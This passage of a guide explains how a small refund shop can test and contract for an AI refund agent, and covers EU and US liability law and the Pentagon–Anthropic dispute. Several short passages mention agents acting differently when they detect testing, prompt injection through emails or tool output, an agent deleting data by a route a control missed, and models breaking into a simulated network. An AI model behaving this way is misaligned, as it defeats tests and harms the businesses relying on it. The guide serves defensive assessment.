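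It is less clear how many buyers check any of this. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a security company, calls monitoring agents as closely as human users "the part nobody budgets for" in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. David Williams, who runs the agent-security company FIOR, says many companies have told FIOR that they can't benefit from AI until they trust the controls on their agents. These are impressions from people who sell such controls, and a survey by somebody with nothing to sell would be better evidence. The UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey, whose 2026 edition is mentioned in Osborne Clarke's legal update *Cyber security* (2026), could include questions about these checks.

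A sensible check for the refund shop has four steps: a questionnaire, a review of documents, a demonstration of each control, and a trial. Each step takes longer than the one before, so the shop can save time by stopping early if a vendor does badly. The hours below are rough guesses for a small business.

### The questionnaire

The Cloud Security Alliance's 320-question assessment is a good place to start, because the shop may find the vendor's answers in the STAR registry before it contacts anyone. The shop can read just the answers on access, logs and changes.

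A long standard questionnaire helps a buyer find subjects the vendor has never considered, but it is less useful for establishing what happens in practice. Before December 2025, AWS could truthfully have answered that changes like the ones Kiro made normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers reportedly skipped that step.

The shop will learn more by adding a few questions that need a specific answer:

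- Which credential does the agent use for our Stripe account, what else uses it, and when does it expire?
- Which outside addresses can the agent reach?
- Does fixed software decide when a refund needs approval, or does the model?
- What happens to refunds already in progress when we stop the agent?
- Which model version handled refunds last week, and who approved the last change?

The third question comes from the joint guidance, in which the agencies want people, rather than the agent, to decide when the agent needs approval. A vendor that answers "the model asks when it's unsure" has described a behaviour of the model, which the shop would have to test like any other.

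A vendor can lie in its answers, but honest mistakes are probably more common. The salesperson who fills in the form may describe the company's policy or a control in a different product. Writing five good questions and reading the answers takes the shop perhaps two hours, so there is little reason to skip this step even though the answers are weak evidence.

### The documents

The shop should next ask for evidence behind the most important answers. A Type 2 SOC 2 report can show whether staff followed a rule for months, which no demonstration can. The shop should also ask for the full results of any outside tests, a list of the permissions the agent needs, and the complete log of one refund that a control blocked.

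If the log of a blocked refund shows the email, the model version, the requested amount and the rule that stopped the refund, the vendor can probably explain a future mistake. If the vendor can't find a blocked refund, either its controls have never stopped anything or it doesn't record what they stop. The agencies warn that agents' logs can be long, repetitive and hard to interpret, so a vendor that stores everything may still be unable to answer a simple question about one refund.

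Vendors choose which documents to send, so the shop should check the product, version and dates on each. An excellent test report from March may describe an agent that ran on a different model. Reading the documents properly might take a day, and the shop will probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

### FIOR's 72 claims

The assessment of FIOR's product is an example of a more useful document, though it still leaves some things out. FIOR, a British company founded in 2025, sells a gateway between agents and the systems they use. The gateway checks each action against the customer's rules and is meant to block forbidden ones before they run. In November 2026 FIOR announced that the security firm NCC Group had assessed the gateway against 72 claims, using a method from the NCSC.

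The NCSC's *Making principles based assurance a reality* explains that security principles are too imprecise to assess directly, so the agency breaks each one into claims that describe the ideal case. One principle in the NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) is that a product should enable the logging and monitoring of security events. It has five claims: the vendor has defined all such events, the product logs each one, the logs have a defined format, nobody can tamper with them unnoticed, and only authorised people can read them. An assessor can look for evidence of each claim in documents, interviews or test results. (That edition has 70 claims. The NCSC reviews the list every autumn, so NCC Group probably used a later one.)

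NCC Group could grade each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. It found none unmet and one in doubt, because FIOR had not shown that people with disabilities could securely install, use and maintain the gateway. A single pass mark, unlike separate grades, would hide this doubt, which could matter a great deal to a company whose security administrator is blind. According to the standards body BSI, the scheme sets no minimum level so that buyers don't rely on a certificate that may not suit their risks.

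But the assessment does not cover whether the gateway works as intended, so a gateway could meet all 70 claims in the 2025 edition and still let through a refund that it should block. The NCSC designed the scheme to judge how well a product withstands attacks from public networks such as the internet, and leaves the product's intended function, including any security function, to other assessments. Of the 70 claims, 45 concern how the company builds, distributes and supports its software, and the other 25 concern the product itself.

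The assessors also worked from evidence that FIOR supplied, and their findings apply only to version 26.2. NCC Group (2025) was one of three laboratories accredited when the scheme began, so FIOR at least had to use an approved assessor to get an independent result. Vendors can also assess themselves against the same claims, so a buyer should check who did the assessment.

The published report is detailed enough to compare with the company's marketing. FIOR says that no information leaves the customer's organisation, but NCC Group's report records outbound connections to a system that FIOR hosts. Biometric Update points out that the report doesn't specify what those connections send. They might carry only software updates, which would make the claim careless rather than seriously misleading. A buyer can now ask FIOR what the connections send, a question that a certificate alone would not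 have prompted.

### Demonstrating each control

The shop can break down its own requirements in the same way. "The agent can't issue large refunds" breaks down into four claims: software outside the model enforces the limit, the limit covers every way of issuing a refund, the agent can't change the limit, and the log records each blocked attempt. The vendor can demonstrate all four by trying to break the rule while the shop watches.

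The forbidden request should use the agent's key without going through the model. If an engineer sends a $900 refund request straight to Stripe with that key, and Stripe holds it for approval, the shop learns that the limit works even when the model makes a mistake. A refusal from the agent would only show how the model behaved once.

| Control | What to try | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Cancel the agent's key | The agent loses access and nothing else breaks |
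| Least privilege | Use the key to change the shop's bank details | Stripe refuses |
| Refund limit of $50 | Request one $900 refund, then 20 refunds of $45 | Stripe holds the first request, and a second rule catches the burst |
| Short-lived credentials | Reuse an expired credential | The service refuses it |
| Network access | Have the agent's computer open a web page the shop owns | The page receives no visit |
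| Protected logs | Use the agent's credentials to delete a refund record | The record survives |
| Shutdown | Stop the agent partway through 50 test refunds | No further refunds go out |

The refund test includes 20 small requests that also add up to $900, because a vendor could demonstrate a working limit on single refunds even if the agent can still give away the same amount through smaller ones.

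Repeating the same request 300 times would add almost nothing to a test of fixed rules like these, because Stripe applies the same rule each time. Trying different routes is far more useful. A demonstration on Railway's website would have shown its 48-hour delay working, but would have missed the route that the PocketOS agent used.

A control can also work at first and fail later. The agencies describe a fictional customer-support agent that checks its permissions only when it starts. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to it, uses the outdated permissions and eventually reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. To test for this, the shop can remove a permission while the agent is running and repeat a request that worked a minute earlier.

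A vendor can most easily pass a demonstration without being safe by using a specially prepared account. The shop should ask for its own test account, with the settings it plans to use, and compare them with the live settings afterwards. If a control works only on live accounts, employees can buy a few cheap mugs and try to get refunds. The tests might take a day, including preparation, and require someone who can read Stripe's logs. A large vendor may refuse to do this for a small customer, but the shop controls its own Stripe account and can run many of the tests there alone.

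### A trial with harmless data

The shop needs a trial with many realistic cases to see whether the agent accepts false stories about broken mugs, because a demonstration can't show that. It could take old complaints, replace names and other personal details, and send them to an agent connected to a Stripe sandbox. The shop already knows how its staff decided those complaints, so it can compare the agent's decisions with theirs, though it should check a few of the staff's decisions too.

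Suppose the agent handles 300 complaints without a failure. An agent that fails 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing this, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For larger trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

| Independent cases, no failures | Failure rate is probably below | Failures that this allows in 20,000 tasks |
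|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

The last column shows how many mistakes the trial can't rule out, not how many to expect. A clean trial of 300 is too small to rule out 200 mistakes next month, but the agent might make none.

The shop can combine this result with its refund limit to estimate how much it could lose. If each task can produce at most one refund, and a demonstration has shown that no refund above $50 goes out without approval, 200 failures could cost at most $10,000 in unapproved refunds. The shop could reduce that figure to $1,000 by testing 3,000 complaints, or to $4,000 by lowering the limit to $20. Lowering the limit takes almost no work, but employees would then have to review more refunds.

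The cases also have to be independent. If someone writes 30 complaints and rewords each one ten times, the agent may treat all ten versions alike. The shop would then learn little more than it would from 30 cases, which leaves failure rates of up to 9.5% possible. Some rewording is still worth including, because the agencies warn that small changes in wording can affect agents' test results, but the shop should not count every version as a new case.

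Testing the risky cases separately also helps. Suppose one complaint in 20 is false, which makes 1,000 false claims in a month of 20,000 tasks. A random sample of 300 complaints would contain only about 15 false ones. If the shop instead tests 300 different false claims and the agent rejects them all, the shop can be fairly confident that the agent will accept fewer than about ten a month. This holds only if the invented claims resemble real ones. The shop still needs to test ordinary complaints to check whether the agent refuses honest customers.

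One failure in 300 only raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If the vendor fixes that failure, the shop needs new complaints to bring the limit back down. A perfect score on the same 300 would not lower it, because the vendor has already seen them.

A vendor could pass a trial by using a better model than it will use later, or by having employees quietly correct the agent's answers. The agent may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which the agencies list as a known problem. Realistic names, dates and spelling mistakes in the test cases make detection less likely. The agencies also accept that tests of agents capture real conditions only partly, and that this makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". That overstates the difficulty for a question like the refund shop's, because a trial can easily expose an agent that accepts one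 false claim in ten. The description is fairer for rare failures and determined attackers.

Partly for these reasons, the agencies recommend giving agents access and autonomy gradually. The shop could approve every refund by hand for the first month, count the agent's wrong proposals, and raise the approval threshold only if the count is low. This tests the agent on real customers before it can spend money alone. The reviewers need to read the complaints, though, or the count will mainly measure how often they agree with the agent.

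Trials take more staff time than the other steps. If an employee needs two minutes to check each result, 300 cases take ten hours and 3,000 take 100. Software can compare the amounts, but someone still has to read what the agent told the customer. The shop could also hire specialists to attack the agent. CREST, a non-profit for security firms, has launched a standard and accreditation for companies that test AI systems, which should help buyers choose one. Few shops selling $40 mugs would need such a test, but a vendor with hundreds of these customers could reasonably pay for one.

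### Testing again after a change

These results describe the agent as it was on the day of the test. The agencies recommend evaluating agents when their model, tools or access change, but the shop doesn't need to repeat every test each time.

After the agent's permissions change, the shop should repeat the forbidden requests that the change affects, which takes minutes. It should also rerun a few complaints, in case the agent now promises refunds it can't issue. When the vendor adds a tool, the shop should test forbidden requests specific to that tool and complaints that lead the agent to use it. If the vendor connects the agent to a delivery company's tracking service, for example, the shop should test what happens when the service is down or returns text containing instructions.

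A new model needs a new trial, since every decision the agent makes could change, but small differences are hard to detect. Suppose the old model failed three times in 300 and the new one fails six times. If the two were equally good, the new model would still have six or more of the nine failures about a quarter of the time. Running both models on the same complaints helps, because the shop can then read the cases where their answers differ.

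Some controls also need retesting, because a more capable model may get past a barrier that stopped its predecessor. In tests by AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the NCSC still urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

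Stripe will refuse any request that the refund agent's key doesn't permit, however capable the model is. The sandbox around the agent is less certain to hold, because a new model may find a flaw that the old one couldn't. After a model upgrade, the shop should therefore ask the vendor whether anyone has tested the sandbox with the new model, and what the model was trying to do in that test.

The shop will know to test again only if it learns that something has changed, and whether the vendor must give notice depends on their contract. As a backup, the shop could send the same 50 complaints to a test copy of the agent every week. If an unannounced change raised the failure rate to 10%, this test would reveal at least one failure more than 99% of the time. If the rate rose only to 1%, it would do so about 40% of the time. The weekly test can therefore detect large changes, but the shop still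 needs notice from the vendor to catch small ones reliably.

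## Contracts with vendors that do not own the model

When the shop asks for a contractual right to notice of model changes, or for a promise that the agent won't issue wrong refunds, the vendor will often reply that it doesn't own the model. An October 2026 legal analysis on Mondaq, written mostly from the buyer's side, accepts this reply for some promises about how the model behaves, but not for promises about data, permissions and logs.

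### The vendor's case and the shop's answer

The refund vendor rents Claude on standard terms that it couldn't realistically negotiate. It didn't train the model, can't see the training data and can't test every answer the model might give. It may get no earlier notice than any other customer that a model will change or be retired. If the vendor promised the shop that its agent would never pay a false claim, it would have to cover each failure without being reimbursed by anyone further up the chain, since AWS's terms make the vendor responsible for the model's output.

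The shop can reply that the vendor chose Claude, built a product around it and charges one price for the combination. A company is normally responsible to its customers for the subcontractors it picks. The shop has no contract with Anthropic or AWS, so if the vendor disclaims all responsibility for the model, the shop has nobody to claim from. The vendor could instead raise its price to cover the risk, or ask for a narrow exception.

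Software companies had much the same argument with their customers when they moved to cloud hosting. Some companies compared a failure at the cloud provider to a power cut, and wanted to exclude it from their uptime promises or pay customers only what they recovered from the provider. Customers objected, and the software companies eventually covered the risk with backup systems, recovery plans, insurance and higher prices. This took years, and early on many customers moved only work suited to the available controls.

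The comparison with cloud software helps the shop only up to a point. Cloud failures were mostly about availability and security, and people notice quickly when a website is down. If a new version of the model gets worse at spotting false claims, the service stays up and keeps issuing refunds. A spare model helps only if somebody notices the decline and has already tested the spare on the same kind of complaints. The vendor therefore has a better reason to be cautious about the model's judgement than those software companies had to be cautious about uptime, but that reason doesn't extend to the refund limits and logs in the vendor's own software.

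### What the vendor can promise about the model

Vendors often promise little about output. Some disclaim all liability for damage from relying on it, including liability for errors and regulatory consequences, according to New England Biz Law Update (2025). Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) points out a contradiction in many technology contracts. The supplier largely controls whether the agent keeps to the customer's permissions, but the customer takes full responsibility for obeying the law.

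The shop's vendor is unlikely to guarantee that every decision will be right. According to Mondaq's analysis, vendors are more likely to promise that an agent will follow an agreed workflow and meet defined criteria. For example, the vendor might promise that 98% of the agent's decisions will match the shop's refund policy, and the two companies might check 300 randomly chosen decisions each month.

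They would need to choose the pass mark carefully. An agent that is right 98% of the time makes six mistakes in 300 on average, but by chance will make seven or more in about four months out of ten. A penalty that starts at seven mistakes would often punish a vendor that had kept its promise. If the penalty starts at 11, that vendor will pay it only about 4% of the time, while one whose agent is wrong 5% of the time will pay it in nearly nine months out of ten. They also have to name in the contract who decides whether a refund was a mistake.

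A vendor that learns of a model change from the model's owner a week beforehand can't give its customer 60 days' notice, but it can promise to pass on the news within two days. It can give the full 60 days for changes it makes itself, because it chooses the date, as the refund vendor would if it moved routine emails to a cheaper model. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that vendors may substitute a new model after the customer has approved the product, and that existing contracts may not provide adequate notice.

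### What it can promise about controls

The wording in this table is invented, but the terms are ones that lawyers who write about agents commonly recommend.

| Term | Too vague to use | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | "The agent assists with refunds" | The agent may refund orders up to 90 days old and change nothing else |
| Approval | "Appropriate human oversight" | A person approves any refund above $50, and every refund once the day's total reaches $1,000 |
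| Model changes | "We may improve the service" | Notice before the vendor's own changes, and within two days of hearing about Anthropic's |
| Incidents | "Notice of data breaches" | Notice within 24 hours of any action outside the agreed limits |
| Logs | "Records on reasonable request" | For each refund, the shop can download the email, model version, instructions and approval |
| Audit | "Reasonable audit rights" | The full outside test report each year, and a test account for the shop's own checks |
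| Suspension | "Termination on 30 days' notice" | The shop can reduce or stop the agent's authority at once, without a penalty |
| Indemnity | "Each party bears its own losses" | The vendor covers customers' claims against the shop when the vendor's controls fail |

Defining the agent's authority precisely also makes it easier to assign blame. Under the terms that Mondaq's analysis proposes, the shop would have a remedy if the agent exceeded its agreed limits, even if it acted entirely autonomously. The terms make an exception for conduct caused by the buyer's own instructions or settings, which would cover the shop that deleted its approval rule and lost $900. Both companies therefore need a log of who changed which setting and when.

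The definition of an incident matters because an agent can do a lot of damage without a data breach. If a customer's email tricks the refund agent into paying, nobody has broken into anything, and a contract that requires notice only of unauthorised access might not cover it. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the parties consider whether their definition includes prompt injection and misaligned behaviour. Even a definition that includes both might not cover the false toilet-paper price, which was an ordinary mistake.

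Audit rights are worth less to a small buyer than they seem. Today's General Counsel's *Be Careful When Contracting Agentic AI to Mitigate Serious Risks* warns that these rights give a false sense of security unless the buyer spends resources using them. Sending an auditor to the vendor could easily cost the mug shop more than a year of the service, so a test account is much more useful.

### What a liability cap leaves with the shop

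A liability cap is the most one company will pay the other under a contract. *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (Loring and Sevener, 2025) reports that AI vendors often set this cap at a month's fees, a year's fees or a modest multiple of those fees.

Suppose the shop pays $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year. A new version of the model starts granting refunds to customers who write that a manager has already approved them. The trick spreads online, and in two weeks the agent pays 1,500 false claims of $40 each, or $60,000. The shop spends another $30,000 on an investigation and temporary staff, for a total loss of $90,000.

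| Cap | The vendor pays at most | The shop bears at least |
|---|---|---|
| One month's fees | $1,500 | $88,500 (98%) |
| One year's fees | $18,000 | $72,000 (80%) |
| Three years' fees | $54,000 | $36,000 (40%) |

The vendor pays these amounts only if it broke a promise. If it disclaimed liability for the model's output and broke no promises, it owes nothing, whatever the cap.

The vendor has a serious argument for the cap, because the same update would affect all its customers at once. If it has 300 customers like this shop and each loses $90,000, the total is $27 million, five times the $5.4 million they pay the vendor each year. Without a cap, the vendor would probably go bankrupt, and the shop would recover little anyway. Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* raises a similar doubt about what an indemnity is worth without adequate insurance.

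A reasonable compromise is to set one liability cap for the model's mistakes and a higher one for failures of the vendor's own controls. With caps of one year's fees and five years' fees, the vendor would owe the whole $90,000 if it had failed to apply the agreed approval rule. The vendor can accept the higher cap more easily because it can test that rule.

The rule is worth more to the shop than a higher liability cap. Holding every refund for review once the day's total reached $1,000 would limit unapproved refunds to $14,000 over the two weeks. If the reviewers caught the other false claims, the shop would save at least $46,000. Raising the cap from one year's fees to three would recover at most $36,000, and perhaps only after a long dispute.

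### Where the 17% figure comes from

Contract surveys seem to confirm that AI vendors promise less than other software companies. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article by Mack for Stanford Law School, reports that 17% of AI contracts include a warranty that the service will match its documentation, compared with 42% of ordinary software-as-a-service contracts. The article uses data from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts.

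Mack also reports that 17% of AI vendor contracts promise compliance with all applicable laws, compared with 36% of ordinary contracts. Loring and Sevener cite an unnamed study for a 17% figure on regulatory compliance and, like Mack, report that 88% of vendors cap their own liability. Both sources are probably using the same data. If so, Loring and Sevener's figures are also more than a year old and cover AI vendors in general rather than sellers of agents.

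Mack describes the AI contracts only as a "sampling", without a number. The reported percentages are 17, 33, 38, 88 and 92, and the smallest sample that could produce all five is 24 contracts, four of which would make up the 17%. A larger sample could produce the same percentages. But if there were 24 contracts, the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly be from about 5% to 37%. The difference from 42% would probably still be real, while the difference from 36% might be chance.

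The warranty may also offer little protection. TermScout's *Contract Clause Database* records whether a vendor warrants that its service will comply with "documentation or specifications". If the refund agent's manual includes a warning that the agent sometimes makes mistakes, a wrong refund might not breach this warranty. Liability caps are not specific to AI, since 81% of the ordinary contracts also have them.

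### Can large buyers set the terms?

The mug shop can't negotiate much of this alone. An essay in Observer proposes that the largest banks, health systems and retailers agree on minimum terms, as far as antitrust law allows. These would include test results relevant to the intended use, access to evidence after an incident, and a right to suspend the agent. Smaller companies would benefit as vendors changed their products to meet those terms. PACT AI, a group whose members include the US National Retail Federation, began work on independent verification of AI systems in the summer of 2026. It is too early to know whether its members will adopt common requirements.

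Amelia Williams of Trilateral Research is less hopeful about buyers' power, arguing in another Observer essay that a few dominant AI providers can set and change terms without negotiating, and that customers find it hard to switch. Williams says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for 88% of business use of language models but gives no source. The figure is consistent with the AI Agent Index, in which almost all the products from outside China relied on those companies' models.

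Both essays could be right, because buyers need different things from different suppliers. Any of the many agent vendors can offer a stop button or downloadable logs without asking a model developer, and a large group of buyers has a good chance of making these terms standard. But a vendor can't promise longer notice before a model changes unless the developer agrees, and a developer that every vendor needs has less reason to agree.

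Regulators can help buyers who have little bargaining power. Mayer Brown reports that in October 2025 New York's financial regulator told the companies it supervises to address AI in their vendor contracts and specify audit rights. A bank negotiating with a vendor can then say that it isn't free to give up those rights.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The refund vendor complains that it has too little influence over the model it uses, whereas the US Department of War (the Pentagon) excluded Anthropic in 2026 because it thought Anthropic had too much influence over its own model.

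The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and argued that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. So even one of the world's largest buyers got only part of what it wanted by negotiating. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk.

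Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic answered that it could not. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence, which appears in a federal trial court ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to that evidence, a deployed model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before the Pentagon approves it.

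Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views. She also held that the law the Pentagon had relied on, which concerns sabotage by "an adversary", did not apply to Anthropic. The government's behaviour weakened its case. Days before the announcement, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would treat Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the formal decision, Michael emailed the company to say "we are very close here" on a contract.

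Anthropic lost under a second law on 25 September 2026, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that building restrictions into Claude through training counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

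The two rulings can coexist because the laws define the risk differently. But the judges disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought it was punishing criticism, while the majority in Washington thought it was excluding a supplier that had refused an essential contract term.

By the time of the appeal ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority relied instead on Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. Anthropic does have this influence, but only through new versions, which the Pentagon can test and reject. Tests would easily reveal a model that refused whole categories of work but could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, and such a refusal could matter far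 more in a weapon than in a shop. However, every developer trains its models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the remaining difference was whether the government trusted Anthropic.

The shop and the Pentagon therefore need some of the same contract terms, even though they worry about opposite things. Both benefit from being able to test a new version before it goes live while the old one keeps running, and both need a tested substitute in case they lose access to the model. Defence contractors now have to look for indirect uses of Claude in their work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. A vendor that sold the same Claude-based agent to shops and defence contractors might need a different model for the contractors' defence work.

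The exclusion covers the Pentagon and its contractors' work for it, not the whole federal government. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case.

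## Who is liable under European law and in North American courts

An applicant rejected by a hiring agent, or a customer misled by the refund agent, usually has no contract with the agent's vendor or the model's developer and so has to rely on the law. The European Union has divided duties among the companies in the supply chain in advance, while North American courts are deciding much of this liability case by case, after something has gone wrong.

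### Who must do what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models, companies that sell AI systems, and organisations that use them. Under the Act, Anthropic is the provider of the refund agent's model, the vendor is the provider of the system, and the shop is the deployer. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, so it applies to Anthropic.

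Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required model providers to give vendors documentation that explains what a model can and can't do. Providers of the most capable models must also run adversarial tests, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, vendors have had to design their agents so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that this summer's amendments did not suspend the duties on models or generally delay those on transparency.

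The heavier duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are mainly safety-related parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems intended for one of eight sensitive areas, including education and employment. The vendor must manage the system's risks, check the training data for bias, measure the system's accuracy, and build in logging and human oversight. The vendor must also give buyers instructions that disclose the system's known limits. The buyer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the vendor about serious incidents.

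None of these heavier duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Vendors change models so often that few agents will stay the same for long, but the regulation doesn't settle whether a new model alone is a significant change.

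### When a buyer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the Act, a buyer takes over the vendor's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. This rule also starts in December 2027.

If an employer buys an agent that sorts email and schedules meetings, then rewrites its instructions so that it ranks job applicants, the employer would become the provider, because Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists recruitment as a high-risk use. If the employer had bought an agent built for hiring, its role would depend on what it changed. It would remain a deployer if it chose among settings that the vendor had already assessed. Feeding the agent applicants' social media posts, which the vendor had never considered, might well make it the provider.

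The original vendor must then provide technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give the employer access for testing. But the vendor has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of sale might be enough. An employer that ignored it could have all the duties of a provider without the information needed to carry them out. This is fair to the vendor, but applicants would face an agent that nobody was in a good position to test.

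Providers of high-risk systems must also have written agreements with the companies that supply their models and tools, setting out what information and technical access the suppliers will give them. Breaking this duty, or the duty to help a new provider, can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The refund vendor's agent isn't high-risk, so the vendor can't use this rule to demand more from Anthropic.

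| Duty under the AI Act | Controls or testing? | Altered hiring agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the model and test the most capable ones | Testing | Model developer, now | Anthropic, now |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | A control on what the agent discloses | The vendor, now, if the agent talks to applicants | The vendor, now |
| Measure accuracy and check data for bias | Testing | The employer, from December 2027 | Nobody |
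| Build in logs and human oversight | Controls | The employer, from December 2027 | Nobody |
| Oversee the running agent and keep its logs | Controls | The employer, from December 2027 | Nobody |

The refund agent is typical. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The paper describes an experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The Act would not treat that agent as high-risk either. This is reasonable, because the high-risk rules are meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, and a shop can protect itself from losing money.

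Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that agents widen the knowledge gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. With the refund agent, for example, Anthropic must tell the vendor about the model's limitations, but the Act doesn't require the vendor to tell the shop. The shop may therefore set the refund limit without knowing about them.

### Compensation for defective software

Regulators enforce the AI Act with fines, which don't go to the people an agent has harmed. Those people may be able to claim compensation under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). Covington (2025) explains that the directive extends to AI and other software and makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault. A claimant therefore has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

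A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could foreseeably use it, how secure it is and whether it can keep learning after the sale. An agent that follows instructions hidden in an email could therefore be defective even if it works as designed.

A customer who can't see the agent's logs would struggle to prove this, so the directive helps claimants in two ways. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, but a vendor that never tested its agent would have little evidence to offer. Records of controls and tests could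 therefore decide a case, although the directive doesn't prescribe either.

If the vendor built a defective model into its agent, the model's developer can be liable too, as the maker of a component. Each company is then liable to the injured person for the full amount. A customer who suffers €50,000 of damage can collect all of it from the vendor, which can then try to recover a share from Anthropic. If the vendor is bankrupt, the customer can claim all of it from Anthropic. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the customer. However, Anthropic would have a defence if the fault lay in the vendor's design or instructions and not in the model.

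Vendors also remain liable for their updates, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety, as long as the product is under their control. An agent that runs on the vendor's own cloud account effectively stays under that control. In many countries, a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That would be hard to prove for prompt injection, because companies have been publishing test results on it for years.

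### Who can claim, and when

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except property used only for business and data used for professional purposes. Financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy does not by itself support a claim. PocketOS therefore couldn't have claimed under the directive for its deleted bookings, nor could SaaStr for its executive records.

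The directive is little help with either agent's most likely mistakes. When the refund agent pays a false claim, the victim is a company that has lost money. A customer wrongly refused $40 has also lost only money. An applicant whom the hiring agent unfairly rejects would normally have to rely on discrimination law. If the rejection led to a recognised psychological illness, the applicant might have a claim under the directive. That claim might be against the employer, since a company that substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer.

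A physical injury would be different. Suppose a customer asks whether a cracked mug is safe for hot tea, the refund agent says yes, and the mug breaks and scalds the customer. The customer could argue that the agent was defective. The vendor would probably reply that the agent only supplied information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. Courts have not yet decided how to distinguish information from defective software.

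The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set this date, a day earlier than the original text's "after 9 December". Older products stay under the old rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024), claimants have three years to sue once they learn of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product's release, or up to 25 years for injuries that appear late.

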